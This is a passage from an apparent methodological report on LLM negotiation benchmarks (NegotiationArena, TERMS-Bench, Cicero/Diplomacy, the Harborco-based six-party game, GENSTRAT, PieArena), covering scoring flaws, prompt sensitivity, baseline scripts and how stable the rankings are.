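NegotiationArena, the platform that Bianchi and colleagues built, includes a resource-exchange game with a less obvious problem. One player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and the other with 5 of X and 25 of Y. The instructions tell each player to maximise its total resources. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, re-ran the game with six newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and defined the payoff as the net change in a player's item count:

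payoff = (final X + final Y) − (initial X + initial Y)

Neither player can create value under this formula, even though each starts with plenty of what the other lacks. Trading moves items around without adding any, so one player's gain is always the other's loss, and swapping ten X for ten Y earns both players zero.

The instructions don't make this clear. Ríos and colleagues kept the goal general so that agents could choose to collect one resource or diversify. An agent that diversifies has read its instructions reasonably but may lose points for it. In 2024, Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4 often offered ten X for three Y and explained that it wanted to diversify its portfolio. That trade scores −7. They suggest that this habit explains why GPT-4 beat Claude-2.1 on wins but not on payoff.

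Their published payoffs also allow a rough test of the score. They give the second player's average for each pairing of different models, and the first player's average must be the same number with the opposite sign. Averaged over both roles, Claude-2 gained 0.6 items per game and Claude-2.1 gained 0.5, while GPT-4 lost 0.4 and GPT-3.5 lost 0.7. An agent that refused every trade would have scored 0 and finished third out of five, ahead of GPT-4, which Bianchi and colleagues considered the best negotiator overall. The gaps are small and may be partly luck, but a negotiation score should clearly rank a good negotiator above an agent that never trades.

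Stating what the items are worth fixes this. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes a version in which each agent has its own value for a unit of each resource. Suppose that Y is worth 4 points to GPT-4 and 2 to its opponent, and X is worth 1 to both. If GPT-4 trades ten X for three Y, it gains 2 points and its opponent gains 4, even though GPT-4 ends up with seven fewer items.

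Adding metrics doesn't solve the problem unless they reflect value. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), which reuses the same three games for 4,320 negotiations, includes trade volume as a metric, meaning the number of items that change hands. Trade volume usefully describes how agents behave, but if it counted towards a ranking, agents could raise it with large, pointless swaps.

### A counterpart with known rules

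The counterpart in TERMS-Bench is a program, so Zhang and colleagues can compare each agent's result with the best achievable one. Before each game, the program draws the counterpart's type, which consists of three hidden facts: its limit, its urgency on a scale from 0 to 1, and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive).

The program then follows fixed rules for up to ten rounds. It never accepts a price beyond its limit. The probability that it accepts any other price rises with the quality of the offer, its own urgency and the approach of the deadline, and also depends on how the agent has been conceding. If it doesn't accept, it may walk away, but only from the middle of the game onwards and only when the agent's offer is beyond its limit. Otherwise it moves part of the way from its last price towards its limit.

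With neutral stance and medium urgency, the program moves the price about 26% of the remaining distance to its limit each time. A seller with a limit of 400 that opened at 600 would go to 548 and then to about 510, plus or minus some random noise. If the agent has just made a large concession, the seller moves less, so agents that concede quickly get less in return. After the program chooses a price, a language model writes the accompanying message but cannot change the price.

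Knowing these rules, Zhang and colleagues can work out the best achievable result by backward induction, solving the last round first and then working back to the start. In a made-up two-round game, a buyer values an object at 60, and the seller's limit is 40 or 50 with equal probability. The seller accepts any price that meets the limit.

If the buyer offers 40 in round one and the seller refuses, the buyer knows that the seller's limit is 50, so it offers 50 in round two and gains 10. Opening at 40 therefore earns 20 half the time and 10 half the time, for an average of 15, which is the best achievable. A buyer that always opens at 50 closes every deal but earns only 10, two thirds of that average.

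After every move, the real calculation updates the probability of each combination of limit, urgency and stance. It also reads the counterpart's tone directly, whereas the agents have to infer it from the messages. Zhang and colleagues say the result is the best play against their simulator, not a standard for negotiating with people.

Thirteen language models each played the same 1,800 games, and in a third of those games no deal was possible. The table shows six of the models and the script that concedes 30% at a time. The first three columns cover only games in which a deal was possible.

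| Agent | Deals closed | Surplus obtained | Share of best achievable | Games with a serious violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 76.3% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 76.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 66.6% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.1% | 65.9% | 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 56.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 22.2% | 0% |
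| 30% script | 99.9% | 38.7% | 42.7% | 0% |

Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 95% of the possible deals, so the main difference between them was how much surplus they captured. Doubao closed slightly more deals than Claude Opus 4.6 but captured much less surplus. The two leaders, Claude and GLM-5.1, are too close to rank because the margins of error are about 1.5 points. But GLM-5.1 sometimes broke a hard rule, for instance by offering a price beyond its own limit, and a company might reasonably prefer Claude for that reason alone.

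The games in which no deal could benefit both sides didn't separate the models either. Only Qwen3.6-Plus ever signed a deal in them, in 0.17% of cases. Bergemann and colleagues, by contrast, observed losing deals in their price game, so a model that walks away in one set-up may not do so in another.

Skill at reading the counterpart turned out to be a poor guide to surplus. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about the counterpart's type, yet it came ninth in surplus. To find out why agents fell short, Zhang and colleagues replayed games with extra information. In one version they gave the agent the correct probabilities for each type, and in another they revealed the type itself. Even after learning the type, GPT-4o mini still had 98% of its original gap to the best achievable result, so its main difficulty was acting on what it knew. For Claude Opus 4.7, the correct probabilities closed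 only 1% of the gap, but learning the actual type more than closed it. (This is possible because the reference calculation has to work with probabilities.)

All 13 models obtained less surplus when the counterpart's messages reflected its real stance than when they were neutral. The drop was 1 to 6 percentage points and was statistically significant for nine models. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made them brittle.

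Simple scripts that concede 1%, 10% and 30% of their remaining room obtained 27%, 29% and 39% of the surplus on this benchmark, far behind the leading models. But a script written around the counterpart's rules could come close to the best achievable play and top the ranking. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the artificial prices with data on 831 Amazon products, the ranking of eleven models stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The counterpart followed the same rules in both versions, so this is evidence that the ranking holds with new prices, but little evidence that it holds with new opponents.

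TERMS-Bench also leaves out persuasion. The formulas for accepting and conceding depend on the agent's offers, and a good argument doesn't change their results.

### Did Cicero win by negotiating?

A good planner might win at Diplomacy without persuading anyone, even though persuasion seems to be the whole point of the game. In this board game, seven players compete for territory in Europe before the First World War. They talk privately, make and break alliances, and then submit their moves at the same time. Meta's program Cicero, published in 2022, scored more than twice the human average in an online league. Much of the press took this as proof that Cicero could negotiate, but the program combined a language model with a strong move planner.

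*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two ways. The researchers first ran 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Sending only messages about moves gained a copy 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that count towards victory) than sending random ones, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Normal messages did no better. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 more supply centres.

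They then ran 24 games that mixed Cicero with human players. A copy of Cicero won 20 of them, but Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. Before each round of talks, the players recorded the moves they planned. The researchers counted a player as persuaded if the player's final moves included a suggested move that was not in the plan. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, and Cicero succeeded in 10.9%.

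So Cicero won more than humans while persuading less. This is strong evidence that its wins came mostly from planning, but weaker evidence that it wrote poor messages. The players knew that some opponents were machines and became good at spotting them. They suspected lies from Cicero twice as often as from each other, though it broke fewer promises, so they may have ignored advice they would have taken from a person. The games among copies are also limited evidence, because Cicero was itself hard to persuade. Having Cicero play humans without sending messages would have shown more directly how much its messages helped.

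*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind between two general-purpose models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2. Each played France against six copies of a small, weaker model. The score combined survival, supply centres and the speed of any win. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 with them, a lead that could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to attack its allies. The standard test had 20 games per model, so the change in the lead is also uncertain. Still, if o3 ranked higher because it was the better diplomat, its lead should have grown when the models could exchange messages.

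An evaluator can run the same test on any benchmark where agents do more than bargain, such as a simulated shop. If the ranking barely changes when agents can only exchange offers without messages, or when they must accept standard terms, it mostly reflects planning, pricing or stock control.

### Three probes for any scoring rule

Three cheap tests catch many of these problems, and the first two need no language model on the side being tested.

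- **Accept everything.** Enter a script that takes the first offer it receives. It should finish near the bottom. If it beats capable models, the score pays for agreement. A second script that accepts any offer within its own limit shows how many points an agent can earn just by avoiding losses.
- **Refuse everything.** This script should score zero on surplus. If it has no score at all, the benchmark is leaving out failed talks. If it outranks real models, they are either making bad trades or gaining something that the score doesn't count, and their transcripts should show which.
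- **Add games with no possible deal.** Mix them in without telling the agents, subtract the losses from any deals they sign, and report the results separately. Some of the gaps between the two limits should be small, because an agent can easily mistake a small gap for a narrow zone of agreement. If the seller needs 61 and the buyer can pay 60, an agent that is too eager to agree has only to give up one more point.

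## Re-run the benchmark with other models, settings and games

Only re-running the negotiations can show whether a ranking would change with a reworded prompt, a repaired parser or a new game. A script that accepts every offer can't show this, though it can expose a weak scoring rule. Two groups at the University of Amsterdam re-ran the six-party game from *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024). Both came to doubt that the game's scores allow a fair comparison of negotiation skill.

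### The game and its two pass marks

The game adapts Harborco, a classroom exercise in Susskind's *Scorable Games* (1985) about a new port. In the benchmark's version, a company wants to build a sports complex on the coast. It negotiates with the ministry that would fund the project, an environmental group, a labour union, the governor, and other cities that expect to lose tourists. The parties negotiate five issues: the size of the grant, the location of the buildings, environmental protection, compensation for the cities, and hiring preferences for union members. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals.

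Each party has a secret table that scores deals out of 100 points, and a minimum score that it needs from a deal. Six copies of one model usually play the six parties. The company opens with its ideal deal, the parties take 24 turns in random order, and the company then proposes a final deal. Software looks up that deal's score for each party.

A deal passes the "5/6-way" criterion if at least five parties get their minimum. The company and the ministry must be among the five, because each has a veto. The "6-way" criterion requires all six parties to get their minimum. By the original count, 55 of the 720 deals in the base game pass the first criterion and 12 pass the second, so a random deal has about an 8% chance of passing the first and a 2% chance of passing the second.

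In one transcript, GPT-4 played the company, whose minimum was 55 points. It first considered a deal with a grant of £1.5 billion (29 points), a mix of onshore and offshore buildings (8), improvements to the environment (0), £200 million in compensation (10) and two union jobs for every other job (5). That came to 52 points, so it cut the compensation to £100 million and proposed a deal worth 57.

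GPT-4 led the original ranking, with a pass rate of 81% and unanimous deals in 33% of games. Llama-3 70B had 60% and 21%, and GPT-3.5 had 20% and 8%.

Abdelnabi and colleagues have good reasons for using such a complicated game. Earlier negotiation tests for language models had only two players or no real interaction, and some were matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player picks a move from a small table. Six parties can form coalitions, and a saboteur can hide among them, which is impossible with two. The researchers can also adjust the difficulty. When they raised the parties' minimums so that only 30 deals passed, GPT-4's pass rate fell to 65%, and with 17 passing deals it fell to 30%. Removing parties makes the game easier, and GPT-4 reached unanimous deals in 90% of games with three players.

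### Faults in the scoring code

Each agent writes private notes and a public answer in separate tags. If a model omitted the tags around its public answer, the original software showed its whole output to the other parties, including the private notes. A GPT-4 judge then counted this as leaking secrets. Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, traced most of the leaks in their own runs to this fault. After they repaired the parser, the leak rate of Llama-3-8B fell from 69% to zero, so the earlier rate had almost entirely measured formatting errors rather than the model's ability to keep secrets.

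The repair also changed the order of the models. Among six small models, Phi-3.5-mini's pass rate rose from 10% to 35%, which moved it from last place to a tie for second. Llama-2-13b fell from a tie for second to last. The rank correlation between the old and new orders is 0.07, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. Pollo and colleagues think the leaked notes helped agents find deals, which fits the four scores that fell but not the two that rose. Luck probably explains some of the reshuffling, since each score is based on 20 games or fewer. The new scores also leave out games in which the parser found no valid answer (8 of 20 for Llama-2-13b), so they have the same weakness as any average over completed games.

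Two other faults could raise any model's score. If the company failed to make a valid final offer, the software used its last valid one. The evaluation script also lowered the company's minimum by 10 points in every game, although the instructions promised the company a 10-point bonus only for a unanimous deal. With the lower minimum, the 52-point deal that GPT-4 rejected would have been good enough. Pollo and colleagues removed both faults but did not rerun GPT-4, so its published scores may be too high compared with theirs.

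*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025), from the other Amsterdam group, describes another scoring problem. The prompt told agents to put deals between special tags, but the scoring code ignored those tags and searched the public answer for option codes. An agent that wrote out the amount of a loan instead of the code "A2" could lose credit for a good deal.

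The two groups even disagree about how many deals pass in the base game. Pollo and colleagues count 55, as the original paper does, while García and colleagues count 77 after correcting what they consider a bug. A computer can check all 720 deals in well under a second, so an evaluator should settle such questions before running any model.

### One prompt for every model

The prompt in this benchmark asks agents to reason in steps, which may include calculating their scores for earlier deals, inferring what the others want, listing three candidate deals, and writing a plan for their next turn. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on GPT-4. GPT-4's pass rate was 15% with all the steps and 81% without the calculations and the candidate list. They then used the 81% version for the other models they added to the comparison.

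This gave GPT-4 an advantage, because the prompt was selected using only GPT-4's results. With all the steps, GPT-3.5 passed 20% of its games, slightly more than GPT-4. A reader who saw only those two results would conclude that the models were about equally good.

Pollo and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of the four steps on two models from 2024. GPT-4o mini's pass rate ranged from 5% to 65%, and Qwen2.5-72B's ranged from 80% to 95%. Chance alone could explain Qwen's range, because 16 sets of 20 games would typically vary by at least that much even if its pass rate were fixed at 87%.

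GPT-4o mini's results vary more than chance would explain, mainly because of one prompt. That prompt included instructions to calculate, list candidates and plan, but not to consider what the other agents wanted, and only 5% of the games passed. Adding that instruction raised the pass rate to 60%. Perhaps the extra steps had focused each agent on its own score. Qwen passed 90% of its games with or without the added instruction.

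Qwen had a higher pass rate than GPT-4o mini under all 16 prompts, by 20 to 85 points. An evaluator could therefore trust the order of the two models on pass rate, but not the size of the gap. On unanimous deals, however, GPT-4o mini tied or beat Qwen under every prompt, reaching 27 to Qwen's 5 over 320 games each. Nearly all of Qwen's successful deals left one party below its minimum. Varying the prompt therefore can't settle which model did better, because that depends on whether the user needs every party to meet its minimum.

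Two models with closer scores did swap ranks when the prompt changed. In García and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o mini passed 80% of its games and Qwen2.5-32B passed 60% with the prompt that had suited GPT-4. With all the steps, GPT-4o mini passed 70% and Qwen2.5-32B passed 100%. Each figure is based on ten games, so the reversal is suggestive at best.

Sampling temperature can also change a model's scores. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0, which makes a model choose its most likely words. At a temperature of 1, its pass rate fell from 81% to 68% and its rate of unanimous deals fell from 33% to 6%.

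Even the style of the instructions can change a ranking. *MEMO* (2026) describes five prompts for Kuhn poker, a simple version of poker played with three cards. All five gave the same rules, but one presented the game as a gladiator fight, another as a spy mission and a third as a path to spiritual enlightenment. The models' ranking changed from prompt to prompt.

A fair comparison would either average each model's results over several prompts or give every model the same budget for tuning its own prompt on games that don't count towards the score. Averaging shows how well a model performs with instructions that weren't tailored to it. Tuning is closer to what a company would do before sending an agent to negotiate.

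### Passing without negotiating

A simple script can also play this game. It starts with a random deal and gives each party a turn, with the company last. On its turn, a party switches one issue after another to the option it likes best, and stops as soon as the deal meets its minimum. The parties never talk or guess what anyone else wants.

In Pollo and colleagues' version, this script reached unanimous deals in the base game 47% of the time, compared with 5% for GPT-4o mini. The script also had a higher pass rate, 63% to 55%. It beat GPT-4's published rate of unanimous deals in the base game and in the benchmark's three other games, though in one of them by a single percentage point.

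The comparison is rough because the original procedure counts each distinct final deal once, however often the script reaches it, so the percentages aren't quite success rates. The results also depend on the script's details. The original version took each party's most important issue first and reached unanimous deals only 28% of the time in the base game, though that is still far above 5%.

The script probably does well because its parties stop asking for more once they have enough. Real negotiators want more than their minimum. Susskind recognised this limitation in the classroom exercise, where players try to score by reaching an agreement and have less reason to maximise their own benefit. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) recall that another simple strategy, MiCRO, which neither learns nor models its opponent, outperformed the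 strongest entries from four older competitions between bargaining programs.

García and colleagues went further and removed the other five parties. The company read the public description of the game and its own secret scores, reasoned alone, and proposed a final deal. GPT-4o mini passed 80% of its games with six agents talking, 80% when the company prompted itself six times, and 90% when it reasoned once. Qwen2.5-32B also found a passing deal on its own. With ten games per setting, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from talking, but the results show no sign of a large one.

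The public description gives clues to what each party wants. It mentions that the environmental group fears for local dolphins and sea lions, and that the other cities want compensation. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to guess the other parties' favourite options before any conversation, and it was right 61% of the time. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 could reason about other people's wishes. It also means that a model that reads well can infer many of the other parties' preferences before the negotiation starts.

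The other parties have little power in any case. They don't vote on the final deal, because the software accepts for them whenever the deal meets their minimum. They can influence the outcome only by persuading the company during the 24 turns. The score also doesn't reward the company for finding a better deal than one that just passes. García and colleagues count 62 Pareto-efficient deals among the 77 that pass in the base game.

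Conversation does seem to help in some versions. With the all-steps prompt, GPT-4o mini passed 70% of its games with six agents and 30% alone. In a variant with greedy agents, Qwen2.5-32B passed 30% with six agents and none alone. These results support a narrower conclusion than García and colleagues' claim that the benchmark fails to measure communication and negotiation. A high score in the base game doesn't require either, which is a problem of construct validity, but harder versions may require both. An evaluator could test this by running every model with six agents and alone, then publishing the difference.

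Sabotage can raise the benchmark's scores. With GPT-4o mini in every role, Pollo and colleagues saw a pass rate of 55% in ordinary games and 90% when the environmental group had instructions to prevent a deal. García and colleagues saw a smaller rise, from 70% to 90%. GPT-4's pass rate had fallen in the same situation, from 81% to 63%. Perhaps an obvious troublemaker pushes the other parties to agree among themselves, but nobody has tested this. It is hard to treat the score as a measure of how well the group cooperates if it rises when one party tries to wreck the talks.

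### The same four models on other games

The benchmark's five games are the base game, a version of it with new names and wording but the same points, and Games 1 to 3, which have new stories and new points. Pollo and colleagues ran three models on all five and compared their results with GPT-4's published results. The table shows the pass rates (the 5/6-way scores), and its last column is calculated from them.

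| Game | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4 | Mistral-Small | GPT-4o mini | Rank correlation with base game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 85% | 81% | 80% | 55% | – |
| Base, reworded | 95% | 86% | 60% | 55% | 1.0 |
| Game 1 | 80% | 65% | 25% | 35% | 0.8 |
| Game 2 | 30% | 70% | 40% | 15% | 0.4 |
| Game 3 | 80% | 86% | 0% | 55% | 0.6 |

The last column uses Spearman's rank correlation. For n models without ties, where d is the number of places that a model moves between two rankings, it is

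correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

In game 2, Qwen drops from first to third, GPT-4 rises from second to first and Mistral-Small from third to second, and GPT-4o mini stays last. The squared rank changes are 4, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 6. With four models, the correlation is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4.

The models rank in the same order when only the wording changes and in a different order in every game with new points. Four models are too few for this to be strong evidence that the base ranking doesn't carry over. A random order of four models has a one in six chance of matching the base order at least as well as game 1's order does.

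The pass rates are also uncertain. With 20 games, a pass rate of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 points. (GPT-4's 81% can't come from exactly 20 games, although 17 out of 21 would fit.) The top three models in the base game are effectively tied, so their order is mostly luck. If Qwen had passed two fewer base games, it would have come third, and the correlations for games 1, 2 and 3 would have been 0, 1.0 and 0.4.

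Some changes are too large to be luck. Mistral-Small passed 16 of 20 base games but none of the 20 in game 3, and Qwen fell from 85% to 30% in game 2. A buyer who picked either model for its base score could have got much worse results than expected. In half of Mistral-Small's attempts at game 3, the company proposed an acceptable deal at some point but didn't end with one. The transcripts might show whether it abandoned these deals as the negotiation went on or made formatting errors in the final turn.

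GPT-4's results come from the original paper, which used more generous scoring code. But even without GPT-4, the other models don't keep their base order in any of the three new games.

The evidence better supports a coarser ranking that places GPT-4 and Qwen above GPT-4o mini and Mistral-Small on average, with no order within either pair. Averaged over the base game and games 1 to 3, GPT-4 passes 76% and Qwen 69%, while GPT-4o mini passes 40% and Mistral-Small 36%.

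Different groups can also get different results from the same game. GPT-4o mini passed 11 of 20 attempts at game 3 for Pollo and colleagues but only 1 of 10 for García and colleagues. A gap this wide is unlikely to be luck. The two groups had repaired different parts of the code, and OpenAI may have changed the model between their runs, but neither group reports investigating the difference.

All five games are about construction projects, and so were the ten more that Pollo and colleagues generated with the benchmark's own prompt. They removed words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt and got more variety, including a dispute over a military budget and the planning of a conference. The points also varied little. Every game had between 55 and 57 passing deals because the designers had aimed for that.

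### Harder games and real votes

By early 2025, the base game was already becoming too easy. Pollo and colleagues tested two open models fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which passed 90% and 95% of their games and reached unanimous deals in 65% and 55%. Abdelnabi and colleagues had planned for this, and anyone can raise the parties' minimums to separate strong models again. But higher minimums may make a passing deal harder to find without making the negotiation harder. The company would still decide alone, so an evaluator should repeat the test without the other parties at each new level of difficulty.

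García and colleagues recommend letting the agents vote. This gives the other parties real power, but it also lets an agent score well by voting for a deal that hurts it. In the game with five parties and five issues used in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), models without step-by-step reasoning often accepted deals below their own minimum, which inflated their agreement rates. Two of the four reasoning models agreed in more than 94% of games, so it is also hard to tell strong models apart with this game.

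*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested games in which one party chose the only offer and all three parties then cast binding votes on it. In 12 games with conflicting interests, each run under two message conditions, groups of GPT-4.1 agents passed 15 of 24 offers under majority rule. Each of those deals left a party worse off than no deal. When all three had to agree, only 2 of 24 offers passed, and both benefited everyone. A benchmark that counted agreements would rate the same model far higher under majority rule than under unanimity.

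A small change in what the proposer saw had a similar effect. In 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B under the unanimous rule, two of the four available plans benefited all three parties, and the party with the most to lose always asked for one of them. The proposer put such a plan to the vote in only 6 games. When the display also showed how many parties would gain from each plan, which the proposer could have counted from the points already shown, the number rose to 31. Choosing a plan at random would have averaged 30.

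## Vary the game and the role

A company that picks its purchasing agent from a price-haggling benchmark assumes that the agent can also negotiate contracts. An evaluator can test this assumption by running the same models in games that pose different bargaining problems. Changing only the story isn't enough, because Pollo and colleagues found that the models' ranking in the six-party benchmark stayed the same when only the wording changed, but shifted when the points changed.

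### Choose games that differ in structure

Some features of a game change what a negotiator has to do. With one issue, an agent can only claim value, while with several it can also create value. A wide zone of possible agreement rewards an agent that holds out for more, and an empty one rewards walking away. Buyers and sellers often get unequal results even when the same model plays both roles. Speaking first may set the terms of the discussion or reveal information to the other side. A short deadline hurts agents that open with extreme demands and concede slowly.

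Suppose an evaluator wants to test games with one issue or several, three ZOPA widths, two roles, two speaking orders and two deadlines. That makes 48 combinations, but role and speaking order can alternate within each pairing, so the evaluator needs only 12 games. Every model should play all 12 against the same opponents. Some games should differ in only one feature, so that if the ranking changes between them, that feature is the likely cause.

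### Split the variation in scores

Once every model has played every game, an evaluator can treat each result as a sum, much as psychologists do with people who negotiate in a round robin:

result = overall average + model effect + game effect + model-by-game interaction + noise

The model effect is how far a model's average over all games lies above the overall average, and the game effect is the same for a game. The interaction measures how much better or worse a model does in one game than those two effects predict:

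interaction = score in this game − model's average − game's average + overall average

If the overall average is 48 points, a model averages 50, and the price game averages 45, we would expect the model to score 47 in the price game. If it scores 60, the interaction is 13 points.

Some of that 13 will be luck, because each score comes from a limited number of negotiations. Repeated negotiations show how large the luck typically is, and the evaluator subtracts its variance. The remaining variances show how well a model's average score reflects its general level across games of the kind tested:

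correlation = √(model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / G + noise variance / N))

G is the number of games and N is the number of negotiations each model played. Repeating the same games increases N, which reduces only the noise. If the interaction is large, the ranking depends on which games the designers chose, and only adding different games will help.

The interaction can also be large when every model keeps the same rank in every game. If strong models beat weak ones by 2 points in an easy game and by 10 in a hard one, the formula counts that difference in margins as interaction. Dividing each game's scores by their standard deviation before applying the formula removes most of this effect.

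Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, made this split for twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 from September 2026. Their software generates two-player card games with betting, which resemble negotiation because players act on private information and guess what the other side has. The models played over 40,000 matches in 50 of these games. The interaction variance first appeared to be 62% of the model variance, but about half of the interaction variance was noise, and removing the noise lowered the figure to 34%.

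Even the corrected figure is too favorable, because most of the model variance came from one very weak model, Llama 3.3 70B. Without it, the interaction was 65% of the model variance, with a 95% interval from 14% to 131%. At 65% and with no noise, models' scores in a single game would correlate at 0.78 with their general level, and their averages over five games at 0.94. When the researchers ranked all twelve models, including Llama, on random sets of five of their 50 games, the median rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.89, but one set in twenty gave 0.68 or less.

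### Innocent reasons for a change in rank

GPT-6 Astra led that tournament but came eleventh out of twelve in one of the easier games. The game has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. The other player can bet with the king or bluff with the jack. In equilibrium, a player with the jack bluffs 9 times in 13, which makes calling and folding equally good for the player with the queen. Astra worked this out and bluffed. Llama 3.3 70B called every time it had the queen, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff against it.

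Nothing here suggests that anyone had tuned Astra for the other 49 games. It had a sound strategy, but it played an opponent that never folded and lost some large pots. The September models also played only one to three opponents in each game, so Astra's score in this game is uncertain.

Other changes in rank happen because two models were nearly tied, or because a model is good at one kind of bargaining and bad at another. Comparing games that differ in only one feature helps distinguish these cases from gaming the benchmark. Suppose a model leads when the ZOPA is 20 wide but falls to the bottom when it is 30 wide, with the same role and wording. If the drop recurs in a rerun, the model probably relies on a narrow strategy, although its developer may not know. A model that leads in every price game and trails in every contract game more likely has a real but limited skill.

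### Thirteen models in three business games

Zhu and colleagues adapted the games in PieArena from negotiation courses for MBA students. They began with 326 chat models, of which 232 responded reliably. Each of these negotiated with a copy of itself over a building site. The buyer insisted on using the site freely and the seller on preserving its current use, so no price could satisfy both. Only 149 models walked away in all six attempts. Of those 149, 20 always reached a valid deal that beat both sides' BATNAs in six negotiations over a job offer. The researchers then dropped unstable, slow and near-duplicate models and added new ones as they came out. They ended with 13, all released in 2025.

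This screening excludes models that cannot negotiate at all. It also narrows the spread in general skill, so differences between games account for more of the remaining variation, as they did when Shadarevian and colleagues left out Llama.

The models negotiated with each other in three games. In Service Quote, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over a price. Hire Talent is a negotiation over seven issues in a job offer. In IP License, an inventor and a firm negotiate a license for an invention that needs regulatory approval, which the inventor is optimistic about and the firm thinks unlikely. The firm expects a bonus payable only on approval to cost it little, while the inventor expects it to be worth a lot, so both gain by moving money from the upfront payment to the bonus.

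Thirteen models make 156 ordered pairs, and each pair played each game six times. Every model therefore played both roles against every other model, and each side spoke first in half the negotiations. Every game was limited to six rounds, so the results don't show which models would benefit from more rounds.

The rating model predicts the share of the joint surplus that a model will get:

expected share = logistic(own skill − opponent's skill ± speaking-order effect ± role effect)

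The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A single fit to all the negotiations estimates the skills, one speaking-order effect, and a separate role effect for each game. Including the speaking-order and role effects reduced the squared prediction error by about 16%.

In Service Quote, a model in the better role can expect 62% of the surplus against an equally skilled opponent. Moving from the worse role to the better one raises a model's share nearly as much as replacing the weakest model in this game, Baidu's ERNIE-4.5, with the strongest, GPT-5. Speaking first is a disadvantage, and the model that does so can expect about 46% against an equal opponent. If a benchmark assigned roles unevenly, its ranking could reflect the roles models were given instead of their negotiation skill.

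The table shows each model's rank in the two multi-issue games combined and in the single-issue game, with and without a planning harness. The last column shows the percentage of the maximum joint surplus that two copies of the model created without the harness in the job-offer game used for screening.

| Model | Multi-issue | Multi-issue, harness | Single-issue | Single-issue, harness | Joint surplus in self-play |
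|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 11 | 80.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 84.2% |
| Grok 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 75.4% |
| Grok 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 92.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 82.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 80.5% |
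| Grok 3 Mini | 11 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 90.2% |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 12 | 7 | 13 | 13 | 81.4% |
| o4-mini-high | 13 | 13 | 8 | 6 | 78.0% |

Many models with adjacent ranks are effectively tied. Without the harness, the models ranked third to eighth on multi-issue games have skill scores within 0.11 of each other, and each score has a margin of error of about 0.12. But Claude Opus 4.5 really is worse at haggling over a price than at negotiating several issues. With Gemini 2.5 Flash set at zero, it scores 0.18 in multi-issue games and −0.32 in the single-issue game. GPT-5's lead in the single-issue game is also well beyond the margin of error.

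Without the harness, the rank correlations between games are low: 0.22 between Hire Talent and IP License, 0.24 between Service Quote and IP License, and −0.10 between Service Quote and Hire Talent. After a rough correction for noise, the variance in the published skill scores is about 0.009 for models and 0.062, about seven times as much, for the interaction between model and game. This estimate is crude because it rests on three games, and the data are compatible with no general skill at all or with a general component about as large as the interaction. If the estimate is right, models' average scores over these three games have a correlation of only about 0.55 with their general skill.

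The rankings from the two multi-issue games don't match well either, and the combined ranking doesn't show this. Gemini 3 Pro came second in Hire Talent and tenth in IP License. The rating model gives each Hire Talent negotiation less weight because shares vary so much from one to the next, so the combined score lies only about a fifth of the way from the IP License score to the Hire Talent score. The combined ranking therefore mostly measures performance on one licensing contract with two terms, rather than multi-issue skill in general.

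The ratings also leave out failed negotiations, because there is no surplus to share. Gemini 2.5 Flash is rated fifth on multi-issue games, although it reached a deal in only 81% of them. It ranks ninth by plain average share, and eleventh if a failed negotiation counts as a share of zero.

### What the planning harness changed

The harness adds two private steps before each message. In one, the model summarises the offers so far and guesses what the other side cares about. In the other, it sets a goal and chooses tactics for its next message. Every model got the same instructions, and in these rounds both sides used them.

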